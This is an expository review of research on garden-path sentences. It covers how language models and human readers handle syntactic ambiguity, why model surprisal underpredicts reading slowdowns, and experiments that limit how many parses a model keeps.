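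Even a parallel model could reasonably conclude that the original openings contain an error. Suppose that before "that the", the relative clause has a weight of 1/1,000 and gives those two words a probability of 1/10. The complement clause has almost all the remaining weight and gives the same words a probability of 1/5,000, as a typing error. After those words, the error reading is about twice as probable as the relative clause.

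relative clause: 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

complement clause with an error: about 1 × 1/5,000 = 1/5,000

The error is twice as probable as the correct completion, so this model would make it two times out of three, even though it kept the correct parse throughout. A larger model may make the error more often if it has learned how rare such relative clauses are.

The materials make an error an even more likely explanation. One opening contains "that he had been baked a cake for", and another ends "trying to avoid that the arrestment". Cao and Schuler also had no unambiguous control. Replacing the first "that" with "whom" would have provided one, and shown whether larger models failed because of the ambiguity or because the sentences were odd.

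Their final experiment used complete clauses. In a sentence beginning "John's mother told the builder that John's father had arranged to pay", a model had to choose between "herself" and "himself" after "and was proud of". Only "herself" fits the correct parse. Larger models again tended to do worse, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.1), and a model could also choose "himself" because John's father is closer to the pronoun than his mother is. Cao and Schuler conclude that the models don't maintain explicit syntactic structures, but these results don't establish that. Their paper also leaves open whether the trend reverses in models larger than Llama-2.

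### How long the extra surprisal lasts

If a model has fully adopted the correct parse at "ran", the words after it should be no more surprising than in an unambiguous sentence. Baitalik and Datta (2026) applied this idea to 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences (41 NP/Z, 35 NP/S and 24 MV/RR) in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*. They measured the extra surprisal at the disambiguating word, then summed the extra surprisal over a fixed stretch of the sentence.

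The researchers compared two types of model. Causal models, such as GPT-2, are the kind discussed so far. Masked models, such as BERT, learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Two of the four causal models failed the checks for scoring errors, which left only GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium.

At the disambiguating word, the extra surprisal averaged 3.09 for the causal models and 1.32 for the three masked models. The paper doesn't specify the unit. Most of the difference came from NP/Z sentences, where the averages were 6.18 and 2.51. The masked models varied widely on these sentences, from 4.33 for RoBERTa to −0.15 for DeBERTa, which showed no reliable effect.

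The extra surprisal, summed over a stretch of words, was 4.79 for GPT-2 and 4.87 for GPT-2-medium. Whether this indicates slow recovery depends on where the stretch begins. The paper describes it in one place as following the disambiguating word and in another as including it. If the stretch includes that word, the word accounts for about 3 of the 4.8 units and the later words add little. If it doesn't, the later words together add more extra surprisal than the disambiguating word, and the models recover slowly.

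The masked models' smaller effects don't show that they kept more parses. To score "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the researchers hid that word but left "into the woods" in the input, so the model always processed the ambiguous words with later context available. Baitalik and Datta make the same point and warn that the two kinds of score aren't on a common scale.

Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, describe a fairer way to test masked models. They run the model on the first word, then on the first two words, and so on, starting from scratch each time. This gives vectors for "the deer" from before and after "ran" is added, so researchers can measure the revision directly. They need an unambiguous control too, because BERT's vectors change a good deal with each new word, even in sentences without a garden path. Since the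 model starts again at every word, it carries no parses forward, so this method can show how its analysis changes but not whether it had kept an alternative.

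## Why human slowdowns are much larger than language models predict

Under the strong version of surprisal theory, a good language model's probabilities should predict how many extra milliseconds readers spend at "remained". The predictions are far too small. The models may be keeping parses that readers have dropped. If so, the shortfall is indirect evidence about how many parses people and models keep. But the shortfall could have other causes, and its size depends on how researchers calculate it.

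### Converting bits into milliseconds

The standard method comes from *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021). It has four steps:

1. Collect reading times for filler sentences, and calculate the surprisal of each word with a language model.
2. Estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, allowing for the word's length, frequency and position.
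3. Multiply this rate by the model's garden-path effect in bits.
4. Compare the result with the slowdown that people show on the garden-path sentences.

The third step relies on the theory's claim that a bit adds the same amount of time in every sentence.

Because of spillover, the researchers estimated separate rates for the surprising word and each of the three words after it. These are the rates for the Wikipedia LSTM:

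| Where the slowdown appears | Milliseconds per bit |
|---|---|
| On the surprising word itself | No reliable effect |
| One word later | 1.10 |
| Two words later | 0.37 |
| Three words later | 0.39 |

The total is 1.86 milliseconds per bit, so a garden-path effect of 4 bits should slow readers by about 7 milliseconds, with more than half of that on the next word.

Van Schijndel and Linzen applied these rates to existing reading times from 224 people for the NP/S and NP/Z ambiguities and from 73 people for the main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) ambiguity. Averaged over the disambiguating word and the next two, people slowed down by 15 milliseconds per word for NP/S, 28 for NP/Z and 22 for MV/RR. The model predicted a slowdown for all three ambiguities but underestimated its size each time. The shortfall was smallest for NP/S and largest for NP/Z.

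A higher rate per bit wouldn't solve the problem. The model's surprisal was slightly higher for NP/S than for NP/Z, while people find NP/Z harder, so no single rate can fit both. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, from 2018, used 4 milliseconds per bit, a rate from a laboratory study of students, and its predictions were still much too small.

They also calculated how surprising the disambiguating word would have to be to explain the slowdown. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 28 milliseconds requires 14 bits, so leaving out the comma would have to make the word about 16,000 times less probable. Even 14 bits is an underestimate, because the 28 milliseconds is an average per word, while the rate of 2 milliseconds per bit is for the total slowdown over several words. The total over three words is 84 milliseconds, which would require about 42 bits.

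Three checks ruled out simple faults in the model. It could produce low enough probabilities, since words in ordinary filler sentences regularly had more than 18 bits of surprisal. It was sensitive to the ambiguity, since it predicted a verb in the control sentences but prepositions or punctuation in the ambiguous ones. Wikipedia's style didn't explain the results either, because a second LSTM trained on soap-opera dialogue, where sentences average 9 words instead of 27, gave very similar predictions.

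### The same test with 2,000 readers

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the Wikipedia LSTM and the smallest GPT-2. Each of their 2,000 participants read only four sentences of any one type, mixed with many others, so they had little chance to get used to garden paths. The researchers think this is why the slowdowns were larger than in most earlier studies.

On the word after the disambiguating word, people slowed down by 202 milliseconds for MV/RR, 150 for NP/Z and 64 for NP/S. For MV/RR, GPT-2 predicted 7.1 milliseconds and the LSTM 6.6.

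Two effects roughly account for the GPT-2 figure. The model's garden-path effect is about 4 bits, and each bit adds 1.12 milliseconds to the reading time of the next word, for a total of about 4.5 milliseconds. People also read each successive word in a sentence 1.26 milliseconds faster. Omitting "who was" moves "remained" two words earlier, which adds about 2.5 milliseconds.

predicted slowdown = (4 × 1.12) + (2 × 1.26) = 4.5 + 2.5 = 7.0 milliseconds

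More than a third of this small prediction therefore comes from the word's position and has nothing to do with surprisal.

The models also failed to predict which ambiguity is hardest. The three ambiguities clearly differed in difficulty for people, but the models' predictions for them overlapped.

The slowdown also varied widely between individual sentences. For NP/Z, it ranged from 59 milliseconds for the easiest sentence to 258 for the hardest. Results from one half of the participants closely matched those from the other half, so this variation wasn't just noise. Surprisal accounted for about half of the explainable variation between NP/S sentences, and less for the other two ambiguities.

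Parsing ambiguity may not explain the whole shortfall. The same people slowed down by 57 milliseconds on sentences with agreement errors, such as "the doctors stops working". This was about seven times the predicted amount, although these sentences have no correct parse to recover. Readers may still have looked for one, but if they didn't, surprisal also underpredicts difficulty unrelated to how many parses people keep.

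### Why the shortfall is quoted as 10, 30 or 40 times

Researchers quote several figures for the shortfall, although the reading times all come from the same experiment.

| Shortfall | Human slowdown | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 40 times | MV/RR, total over three words: more than 300 ms | 4 bits at 2 ms per bit: 8 ms |
| About 30 times | MV/RR, the word after the disambiguating word: 202 ms | 6.6 or 7.1 ms |
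| About 10 times | NP/S, the same word: 64 ms | About 6 ms |

The range of 10 to 30 times that Yoshida and colleagues quote therefore covers different ambiguities, each measured at a single word. The figure of nearly 40 times fits the total slowdown over three words, but it combines that slowdown with a rate estimated from other readers. The rates that Huang and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 add up to about 3 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, 4 bits predict a slowdown of 12 milliseconds, and the actual slowdown is about 25 times as large.

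The size of the gap also depends on how the reading times are analysed, because some very long pauses can inflate the average. When Huang and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the reading times, the estimated slowdowns fell by about half. Across everything they tested, human slowdowns were then 3 to 27 times as large as the models predicted, compared with 5 to 31 times before.

Yoshida and colleagues excluded reading times above 3,000 milliseconds, instead of the original 7,000, and used a somewhat different regression. In their analysis, the same GPT-2 model predicted 7% of the MV/RR slowdown, 19% for NP/S and 15% for NP/Z, so the human slowdowns were about 14, 5 and 7 times as large as predicted. The gap remains under every method, but its size can change by a factor of two, so it would be a poor basis for calculating how many parses people keep.

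### Giving grammar more weight

Perhaps grammar matters more in human reading than in a language model's predictions. A model trained to predict words improves by learning which nouns are common in which topics, while a reader also needs the sentence's structure to understand it. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* by separating two sources of surprisal.

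"Microbes" is surprising after "the newfound" because it is a rare word, although a noun is exactly what the grammar leads readers to expect. "Trying" is a common word, but in "girls trying to save up" it begins an unexpected structure. The researchers trained LSTMs to predict both the next word and its grammatical category. The categories were detailed enough to distinguish a verb that takes an object from one that doesn't. The probability of each category for the next word is a sum over all the words that could come next:

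P(category) = Σ P(word) × P(category | word)

Syntactic surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the next word's category. Some words could belong to more than one category. "Gathered", for example, takes an object in "gathered a few acorns" but not in "gathered near the tree". For such words, the calculation averages over the possible categories.

The researchers then used the filler sentences to estimate separate rates for ordinary and syntactic surprisal, so that unexpected grammar could slow readers more than an unexpected word. Using both raised the predicted slowdown by 2 to 4 milliseconds at the disambiguating word and by about 1 millisecond at the next word, compared with ordinary surprisal alone. The predicted slowdowns were still less than a tenth of the human ones.

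This suggests that standard surprisal gives grammar too little weight, but that correcting this closes only a small part of the gap. The correction was imperfect because the models chose the right category for only about 84% of words. A category also describes how a single word combines with its neighbours, not the structure of the whole sentence.

### Reading forward and going back

Self-paced reading gives one time per word, so a measured slowdown could combine an ordinary delay on every trial with a long delay on a few. Timkey and colleagues used eye tracking to separate trials on which readers moved forward after first looking at a word from trials on which they went back. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values from models of several designs, with up to 12 billion parameters, including some built to lose part of the preceding text.

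The table shows the garden-path effects at the disambiguating word, averaged over the three ambiguities. The predictions are the largest ones from the best-fitting model of each type.

| Measure | People | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms longer | 12 ms longer |
| How often the eyes moved back | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| Time before moving past the word when the eyes first went back | 313 ms longer | 29 ms longer |

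Surprisal therefore predicts about the right delay when people keep reading, but not how often they go back or how long they then spend rereading. At the next word, the gap in rereading time was even larger, at 584 milliseconds compared with a predicted 29. The one clear exception to the good fit in forward reading was the word after the disambiguating word in MV/RR sentences, where people slowed down by 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction.

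The researchers also tested whether a bit might add more time when a word is already very surprising by comparing disambiguating words with filler words of similar surprisal. For words with 12 to 15 bits, on trials where readers went back, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to move past the following word in filler sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No rule that converts surprisal alone into reading time can produce both numbers. The usual straight-line rule also fails. Even with a generous rate, it would need a garden-path effect of about 34 bits to explain the rereading time, but no word in the experimental sentences had a surprisal above 25 bits under the model with that rate.

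This pattern resembles the race model's prediction that readers need a slow reanalysis on some trials and none on others. Readers who usually keep several parses but sometimes lose the correct one could also produce it. Timkey and colleagues therefore think that prediction and reanalysis both contribute to the slowdowns, but they don't claim that readers keep only one parse.

Eye movements are also an imperfect guide to how a reader parsed a sentence. Readers sometimes look back in unambiguous sentences, and Frazier and Rayner found that some recover from a garden path by pausing instead of looking back. The forward trials could therefore include some reanalysis, which might explain the exception in MV/RR sentences. The forward effect is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 6 to 27 milliseconds, so it could include a modest slowdown that surprisal doesn't predict.

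In a 2025 preprint of the study, Timkey and colleagues reported that people tend to reread the words most useful for correcting the structure. Rereading those words would be a sensible way to repair a parse, and it is hard to predict from the probability of the disambiguating word alone.

### Three explanations of the gap

**People repair their parses.** In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", surprisal may correctly measure how unexpected "remained" is, but on this explanation people then spend extra time building or correcting a parse. Rereading supports this, and so do the answers participants gave Huang and colleagues to questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" after sentences like this one.

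| Ambiguity | Correct answers, control | Correct answers, ambiguous | Drop | Slowdown on the word after the disambiguating word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 78% | 44% | 34 points | 202 ms |
| NP/Z | 63% | 37% | 26 points | 150 ms |
| NP/S | 87% | 79% | 9 points | 64 ms |

The ambiguities that slowed people down most also caused the largest drops in accuracy. A repair that takes time and often fails would explain both results, whereas shifting weight to a parse that readers already had would explain only the slowdown. But three ambiguities are too few to establish the relationship, and people can answer incorrectly for other reasons.

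The main weakness of this explanation is that it doesn't predict how large the slowdown should be. Arehalli and colleagues point out that theories of reanalysis rarely specify how many milliseconds a repair should take in a given sentence. Without such a prediction, a repair theory is compatible with a gap of almost any size.

**Models keep more parses than people do.** If readers have often dropped the reduced-relative parse before they reach "remained", the word will surprise them more than is predicted by a model that still gives that parse some weight. Huang and colleagues consider this likely, citing Aina and Linzen's evidence that language models can represent several parses.

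They found some support in another part of their experiment, with sentences like "Janet charmed the executive of the assistant who decides almost everything", where either person could be the one who decides. When a plural noun ruled out the assistant, people read the following words more slowly than in the ambiguous version, but they didn't when it ruled out the executive. This would happen if readers first attached the clause to the nearer noun and sometimes had to change it. Surprisal theory instead predicts a slowdown in both cases. But the evidence is fragile, because both differences were reliable when they analyzed the logarithms of the reading times.

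A reader who has dropped the correct parse has to find it again, so this explanation usually requires some repair as well. The direct test is to limit how many parses a neural parser keeps and see whether it then predicts slowdowns as large as those in humans.

A language model's probabilities could differ from people's expectations even if both kept the same parses. The model learns from different text than a person does, and usually from much more of it. It also has an exact record of every earlier word.

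Better language models don't seem to close the gap. Timkey and colleagues found that models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, which made the gap wider. Models that forget some of the earlier words also predicted effects that were too small. Huang and colleagues had expected this, because a reader with an unreliable memory could make sense of an NP/Z sentence by imagining a comma after "attacked", which would make "remained" less surprising.

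Timkey and colleagues also argue that the models wouldn't predict forward reading so well if their probabilities were badly wrong. That makes a general error unlikely, but the probabilities could still be wrong on some trials. Suppose readers still have the correct parse on most trials where they move forward, but have lost it on most trials where they go back. A model that always keeps the parse would then give suitable probabilities for the first group and much too high ones for the second. So the good fit in forward reading doesn't rule out the explanation that models keep more parses than people do.

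### Training a model to predict reading times

Most of these studies used language models as they were. Yoshida and colleagues instead asked whether a neural language model could explain the slowdowns if its probabilities were different. They fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning that they continued its training, to make its surprisal predict the reading times from the experiment with 2,000 people. Training reduced this quantity:

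average of (actual reading time − predicted reading time)² + penalty for changing the rates

The rates convert surprisal and properties such as word length into milliseconds. The researchers estimated them from words outside the disambiguating region. Without the penalty, the model learned to assign lower surprisal to those words, which raised the estimated milliseconds per bit. This increased the predicted slowdown without making the disambiguating word more surprising.

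They repeated the training 23 times. Each time they held back one pair of sentences for each ambiguity and removed any training sentences that shared an ambiguous verb or a word from the disambiguating region with those pairs. The model therefore couldn't succeed by memorising that people read "remained" slowly.

The table gives the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 captured on the word after the disambiguating word.

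| Ambiguity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all three ambiguities | After fine-tuning on this ambiguity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% | 54% |

The model trained on all three also ranked them in the same order as people.

Training on MV/RR sentences alone also raised the predicted slowdown for structures the model was not trained on, from 10 to 52 milliseconds for NP/S and from 18 to 49 for NP/Z. Yoshida and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model learned something general about garden paths. But it could simply have learned to make verbs very improbable after a noun phrase that looks like an object. That would produce the same transfer, since all three ambiguities have a verb in that position.

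Fine-tuning made GPT-2 worse at predicting text. Its average surprisal on a collection of stories rose by about 0.6 bits per word piece, and its score on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 82% to 80%. But its surprisal predicted how people read three collections of ordinary text better than before. This is good evidence that the training did more than fit a few strange sentences. It is also consistent with the finding that the models that predict text best aren't the ones that predict reading times best.

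### A difficulty the model couldn't learn

This method's success with garden paths would mean little if it could reproduce any slowdown it was tested on, so Yoshida and colleagues tried it on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that they have to recall "the reporter" from further back in the first version. Surprisal normally predicts the opposite, because "the senator" makes a verb more likely to come next.

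After fine-tuning on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of the human effect, and its predictions for ordinary text became worse in most cases. Fine-tuning therefore has limits, at least with this amount of data.

But the comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers left out spillover for the relative clauses, so they predicted the slowdown at "attacked" from the surprisal of that word alone. For garden paths, they also used the surprisal of the two words before. And even if the method can't imitate a difficulty with memory, it may be able to imitate the time people spend repairing a parse, which the relative clauses don't test.

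### Whether any result could count against surprisal theory

Surprisal theory doesn't say how to find the probabilities a reader gives to words. If researchers are allowed to train a model on reading times until it fits, they may always find a set of probabilities that explains the data. Yoshida and colleagues worry that this would make the theory impossible to refute in practice.

Van Schijndel and Linzen had described an extreme version of the problem, in which someone builds a model that detects each type of garden path and divides the probability of the disambiguating word by whatever number gives the right slowdown. Such a model would fit the data perfectly without explaining why the slowdowns occur. To avoid this, they recommended choosing models by an independent standard, such as how well the models predict text. The original GPT-2 is better than the fine-tuned one by that standard.

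Yoshida and colleagues propose two ways to make the theory testable. One is to restrict how a model acquires its probabilities, for example by training it only on ordinary text and on no more of it than a person encounters. The other is to require that the parses and their weights correspond to something in the brain. Under the second proposal, surprisal and reanalysis would be competing explanations, because a reader who already has both parses doesn't need to build one of them at "remained". Without that requirement, both could be true, since surprisal would describe how much difficulty a word causes and reanalysis would describe what the reader does about it.

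### What the fine-tuned model shows about the number of parses

Fine-tuning GPT-2 closed most of the gap by changing the model's probabilities, so a large gap doesn't prove that people repair their parses. The result doesn't show how many parses a model must keep to produce those probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues didn't examine what had changed inside the model, and very different changes would have the same effect on its output.

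In the earlier invented example, "remained" had a surprisal of 8 bits in two models. One kept both parses and gave the correct one a weight of 1/16, while the other kept only the main-verb parse. Suppose fine-tuning raises the surprisal to 28 bits in both.

- The model with both parses could reduce the weight of the correct one from 1/16 to 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. "Remained" still has a probability of 1/16 under that parse, so its surprisal is 24 + 4 = 28 bits.
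- The model with one parse could reduce the probability it leaves for a word that doesn't fit, from 1/2⁸ to 1/2²⁸. Its surprisal is then 28 bits as well.

Training on reading times can't favour one of these changes over the other, because reading times don't show why people slowed down. If people take 200 milliseconds to repair a parse, training will turn that time into extra surprisal. The fine-tuned probabilities would then reflect repair time rather than what people expected before they reached "remained".

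People's own completions could help check whether a model's parse weights match human expectations. Huang and colleagues asked 332 people to continue the ambiguous openings and recorded which parse each continuation fitted. If people continue "The girl found the lamb" with a verb like "remained" in, say, one case out of ten, a model that gives this parse a weight of one in a million doesn't describe their expectations. The comparison would be imperfect because people had unlimited time to think of a continuation and might have considered parses that they would miss while reading.

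The two-control test would show whether the fine-tuned model's output still gives any weight to the reduced-relative parse. Even if it doesn't, the model's activations could still represent that parse.

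## Limiting how many parses a model may keep

Language models may predict slowdowns that are too small because they keep parses that readers have dropped. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen call this the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis. They tested it with language models that can keep only a fixed number of parses. If the hypothesis is right, a model that keeps few parses should usually lack the correct one when it reaches "remained", and should predict a slowdown close to that of human readers.

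GPT-2 has no setting for the number of parses, so Timkey and colleagues instead used recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), the type of model that Futrell and colleagues had compared with ordinary LSTMs.

### A network that builds a tree as it predicts words

Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, designed a network that produces a sentence and its tree together, one action at a time. It can open a phrase, add a word, or close the phrase it opened most recently. For "The hungry cat meows", the actions are:

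open sentence → open noun phrase → "The" → "hungry" → "cat" → close → open verb phrase → "meows" → close → close

The network gives each action a probability that depends on everything it has built so far. The product of the ten probabilities is the probability of this sentence with this tree. When the network closes a phrase, it compresses the contents into a single vector, and from then on treats "The hungry cat" as one unit.

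An RNNG's prediction for the next word therefore depends on a particular parse of the earlier words. As in Hale's parser, the word's overall probability is a weighted average over the parses. But an RNNG can't use Hale's table of shared parts, because two parses that contain the same noun phrase may give the next action different probabilities. Computing the exact sum over all parses is intractable, as Dyer and colleagues note, so experimenters have to choose how many parses to include.

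### Keeping the best few parses after each word

A beam search extends the most probable partial parses and drops the rest. *Effective Inference for Generative Neural Parsing* (Stern, Fried and Klein, 2017) showed that the simplest version fails for this kind of model. Their model chose among 26 types of phrase but 6,870 words, so opening another phrase usually had a much higher probability than adding the next word. The search therefore kept opening phrases and dropped the parses that added the next word. Even with 1,000 partial parses, it scored only 53 out of 100 on a standard test of parsing accuracy. Stern and colleagues then made parses compete mainly with others that had reached the same word. This method, called word-synchronous beam search, raised the best score to 93.

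In *Language model surprisal underpredicts garden path effects even with limited syntactic parallelism*, Timkey and Linzen illustrate this limit with the sentence "The boy fed the chicken". The table shows five partial parses after "The boy". The last column assumes that the paper's log probabilities are natural logarithms.

| What the parser has built and expects | Log probability | How many times less probable than the best |
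|---|---|---|
| "The boy" is a noun phrase, and a verb phrase comes next | −1.252 | – |
| "The boy" is a noun phrase, and a relative clause comes next | −5.673 | 83 |
| "The boy" is an adjective phrase, and a verb phrase comes next | −10.21 | 7,800 |
| "The boy" is a noun phrase, and another noun phrase comes next | −15.85 | 2.2 million |
| "The boy" is part of an adjective phrase, and a prepositional phrase comes next | −20.12 | 160 million |

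With a beam width of 2, the parser keeps only the first two. It then moves on to "fed":

1. Extend both parses by one action in every possible way. Each can add "fed" immediately or open another phrase first.
2. Rank the results and keep the best, up to a separate and much higher limit.
3. Set aside the parses that have added "fed", and continue extending the others.
4. When enough parses have reached "fed", keep the best two.
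5. Repeat for the next word.

(A few parses that add the word can skip the ranking in step 2, because they would otherwise still lose too often to parses that open phrases.)

The relative-clause parse has only about 1% of the weight after "The boy", so dropping it hardly changes the probability of "fed". Dropping it matters at "remained", which fits only that parse.

A parser with a beam width of 5 can keep parses that no reader would consider, such as the third one in the table, which treats "the boy" as an adjective phrase. Even a parser with a width of 1 isn't strictly serial in Timkey and colleagues' study, because it can compare many ways of adding a word before it keeps the best one. They set the separate limit in step 2 to 1,000 because their hypothesis concerns the parses carried from one word to the next. In the race model, readers also narrow several options to one, but they keep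 the fastest option instead of the best.

### Opening phrases early or late

Timkey and colleagues tested two parsing strategies, which differ in when the parser opens a phrase. A top-down parser opens the noun phrase "The girl" before it reads "The", while a left-corner parser opens it only after reading "The".

The difference matters for reduced relative clauses. When "fed the lamb" is a reduced relative clause, the trees that such parsers usually learn from treat "The girl fed the lamb" as a noun phrase that contains the smaller noun phrase "The girl". A top-down parser has to open both noun phrases before the first word, when nothing suggests that a relative clause is coming. With a narrow beam, the parser may drop this parse almost immediately. A left-corner parser can finish "The girl" before it opens the larger phrase.

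*Modeling Human Sentence Processing with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Yoshida, Noji and Oseki, 2021) compared top-down and left-corner parsing on Japanese, where phrases often begin with several layers of structure. The top-down models needed wide beams to parse well and predict reading times, while the left-corner models did well even with narrow ones.

Timkey and colleagues left out a third strategy, bottom-up parsing, which adds a phrase only after all its words have appeared. In main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) and NP/S sentences, such a parser wouldn't distinguish the two readings before the disambiguating word.

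### Twenty models and twelve beam widths

They trained 20 models, five for each combination of strategy and training text. One text was 42 million words of news. The other, BabyLM, was 100 million words of speech to children, subtitles, stories and Wikipedia articles, and approximates what a person hears and reads before adulthood. An automatic parser supplied the trees. The BabyLM models parsed more accurately than the news models, scoring 92 for left-corner and 89 for top-down, compared with 95 for the automatic parser.

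The researchers ran every model with beam widths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. They used software from Noji and Oseki's *Effective Batching for Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2021), which makes the search 20 to 150 times faster. The test sentences and reading times came from Huang and colleagues' experiment. The researchers again used the filler sentences to estimate the milliseconds per bit, this time separately for each model and width.

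They also added two artificial conditions, because beam width controls only indirectly whether the correct parse is present.

The researchers took the 1,000 parses of an ambiguous opening and removed every one that fitted the correct reading. For "The girl fed the lamb", this left only parses with "fed" as the main verb. They then calculated the surprisal of the next word, "remained", from those parses.

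Even with 1,000 parses, the beam often contained none with the correct reading. To add correct parses, the researchers replaced the ambiguous verb with an unambiguous one. For example, "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation" became "The suspect given the file deserved further investigation". They parsed this version, put "sent" back into the resulting trees and added them to the original 1,000. The model then calculated the probability of each tree with "sent" in it. This guaranteed that the correct parse was present, but it could still have a low weight.

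### What happened to the garden-path effects

Garden-path effects, measured in bits of surprisal, were generally largest at beam widths between 2 and 10, then shrank to a stable level as the beam widened. With a narrow beam, the correct reading also had less weight before the disambiguating word. Effects were larger when models kept only wrong parses than when they were guaranteed to keep the correct one. These results support the idea that losing the correct parse makes the disambiguating word more surprising. For top-down models trained on news, however, the MV/RR effect was only marginally larger at its peak than at the widest settings.

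A beam width of 1 gave the smallest effects, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers inspected the parses and found that most were very poor, in the control sentences as well as the ambiguous ones. A parser that has misanalysed the control "The girl who was fed the lamb" also gives "remained" a low probability, so the difference between the control and ambiguous sentences is small. The result therefore shows how badly these networks parse with one path, not how a competent serial reader would behave, since people who keep one parse usually choose a sensible one.

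The predicted slowdowns, converted into milliseconds, were far too small at every width, for both strategies and all three ambiguities. Timkey and colleagues describe the largest predictions as orders of magnitude below the human slowdowns. Even the models that had only wrong parses predicted slowdowns much smaller than the human ones.

### Why changing the parses can't close the gap

The probability of the disambiguating word is an average over the two readings:

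P("remained") = *w* × P("remained" | correct reading) + (1 − *w*) × P("remained" | wrong reading)

Here *w* is the weight of the correct reading. Because "remained" is much more probable under the correct reading, lowering *w* makes the word more surprising. But *w* can't go below 0, and at 0 the surprisal depends only on the word's probability under the wrong reading.

The table uses the invented probabilities from the two-control test, 1/16 under the correct reading and 1/16,384 under the wrong one. The control sentence has a surprisal of 4 bits. The last column applies GPT-2's rate of 1.12 milliseconds per bit for the next word.

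| Weight of the correct reading | Surprisal of "remained" | Garden-path effect | Predicted slowdown on the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4.5 ms |
| 1/1,000 | 13 bits | 9 bits | 10 ms |
| 0 | 14 bits | 10 bits | 11 ms |

Removing the correct reading more than doubles the effect, but it still falls far short of the 202 milliseconds by which people slowed down on that word in MV/RR sentences. The condition with only wrong parses applies this reasoning to the real models, and its effect is also far too small. Timkey and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem is the probability the models give the disambiguating word under the wrong reading. A different way of dropping parses, such as Jurafsky's cut-off or the random samples that Maina-Kilaas and Levy study, wouldn't change that probability.

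The limit isn't perfectly strict, because each reading covers many parses, and some wrong parses may make "remained" less probable than others do. A parser that kept only those would show a larger effect than the average over all the wrong ones. In the earlier abstract *LM surprisal underpredicts garden path effects even with limited syntactic parallelism*, Timkey and Linzen called this condition a "loose upper-bound". But to close the gap, nearly all the weight would have to be on parses that make the word vastly less probable, and the results contain no evidence of this.

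### Ordinary sentences favour wider beams

The beam width that best predicted garden-path effects was not the one that best predicted reading times for the filler sentences. The garden-path effects peaked at widths between 2 and 10 parses, while the fit to filler sentences improved as the beam widened, with little further gain beyond about 25. A limit on memory should apply to every sentence a person reads, so the same width should have best predicted both.

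Timkey and colleagues see this as evidence against a single fixed limit. Jurafsky's parser, however, uses a relative cut-off instead of a fixed number of parses. Yoshida, Noji and Oseki found that this rule would keep between 3 and 6 parses on average from a beam of 100 in their Japanese models. That is within the range that gave the largest garden-path effects but well below 25, so a flexible limit reduces the conflict but doesn't clearly remove it.

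The poor parses at narrow widths also complicate the comparison. Even if a model that keeps two parses predicts filler sentences badly, people may still keep only two and be better at choosing which ones.

Brain recordings don't show a consistent advantage for keeping more parses. For *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search*, Hale, Dyer and colleagues (2018) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 people listening to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Surprisal from an RNNG reliably predicted the signal when the model kept 10, 20 or 40 parses per word, but not when it kept 60, 80 or 100. This is weak evidence for a narrower limit, because the lack of statistical significance at 60 or more parses doesn't show that those predictions were worse. The model had also learned from only about 25,000 words.

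### Repair, or too much probability for ungrammatical words

Under the main-verb reading, "remained" is ungrammatical, but an RNNG, like other neural models, still gives it some probability. This leaves two explanations of the result. People may spend extra time repairing the parse, which word probabilities don't measure. Or they may give "remained" a much lower probability under that reading than an RNNG does. In an earlier abstract, Timkey and Linzen blamed the models' failure to give ungrammatical words low enough probabilities, and suggested either better-calibrated models or an explicit repair mechanism. The 2026 paper puts more emphasis on repair, but the new experiments don't rule out the other explanation, because they changed which parses the models kept and not how improbable an ungrammatical word was under each parse.

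Yoshida and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 gives disambiguating words low enough probabilities to predict most of the slowdown, but those probabilities may partly reflect the time readers spend repairing a wrong parse.

A rough calculation suggests that better knowledge of grammar wouldn't be enough to predict the full slowdown. Real text contains mistakes, so even someone who knows the grammar perfectly shouldn't treat an ungrammatical word as impossible. Suppose any given word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mistake, and 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes is the word "remained". Its probability under the wrong reading is then 1 in 10 million, a surprisal of about 23 bits. Subtracting the 4 bits in the control leaves a garden-path effect of 19 bits, which predicts a slowdown of about 22 milliseconds on the next word. Predicting 202 milliseconds at the same rate would take an effect of about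 180 bits, and no amount of reading could teach someone that a word is that improbable. Something other than expectations learned from text must therefore cause most of the slowdown, unless each bit slows readers far more in garden-path sentences than in ordinary ones.

The extra slowdown may not come from a successful repair. Readers in Huang and colleagues' experiment also slowed down much more than predicted at agreement errors, which have no correct parse to find. A useful test would measure reading times for "The girl gave the lamb remained calm", where "gave" can only be the main verb, so no repair can succeed. If people slowed down about as much there as they do after "fed", the slowdown would seem to come from meeting a word that doesn't fit, or from searching for a repair. If they slowed down much more after "fed", finding and building the other parse would be a better explanation.

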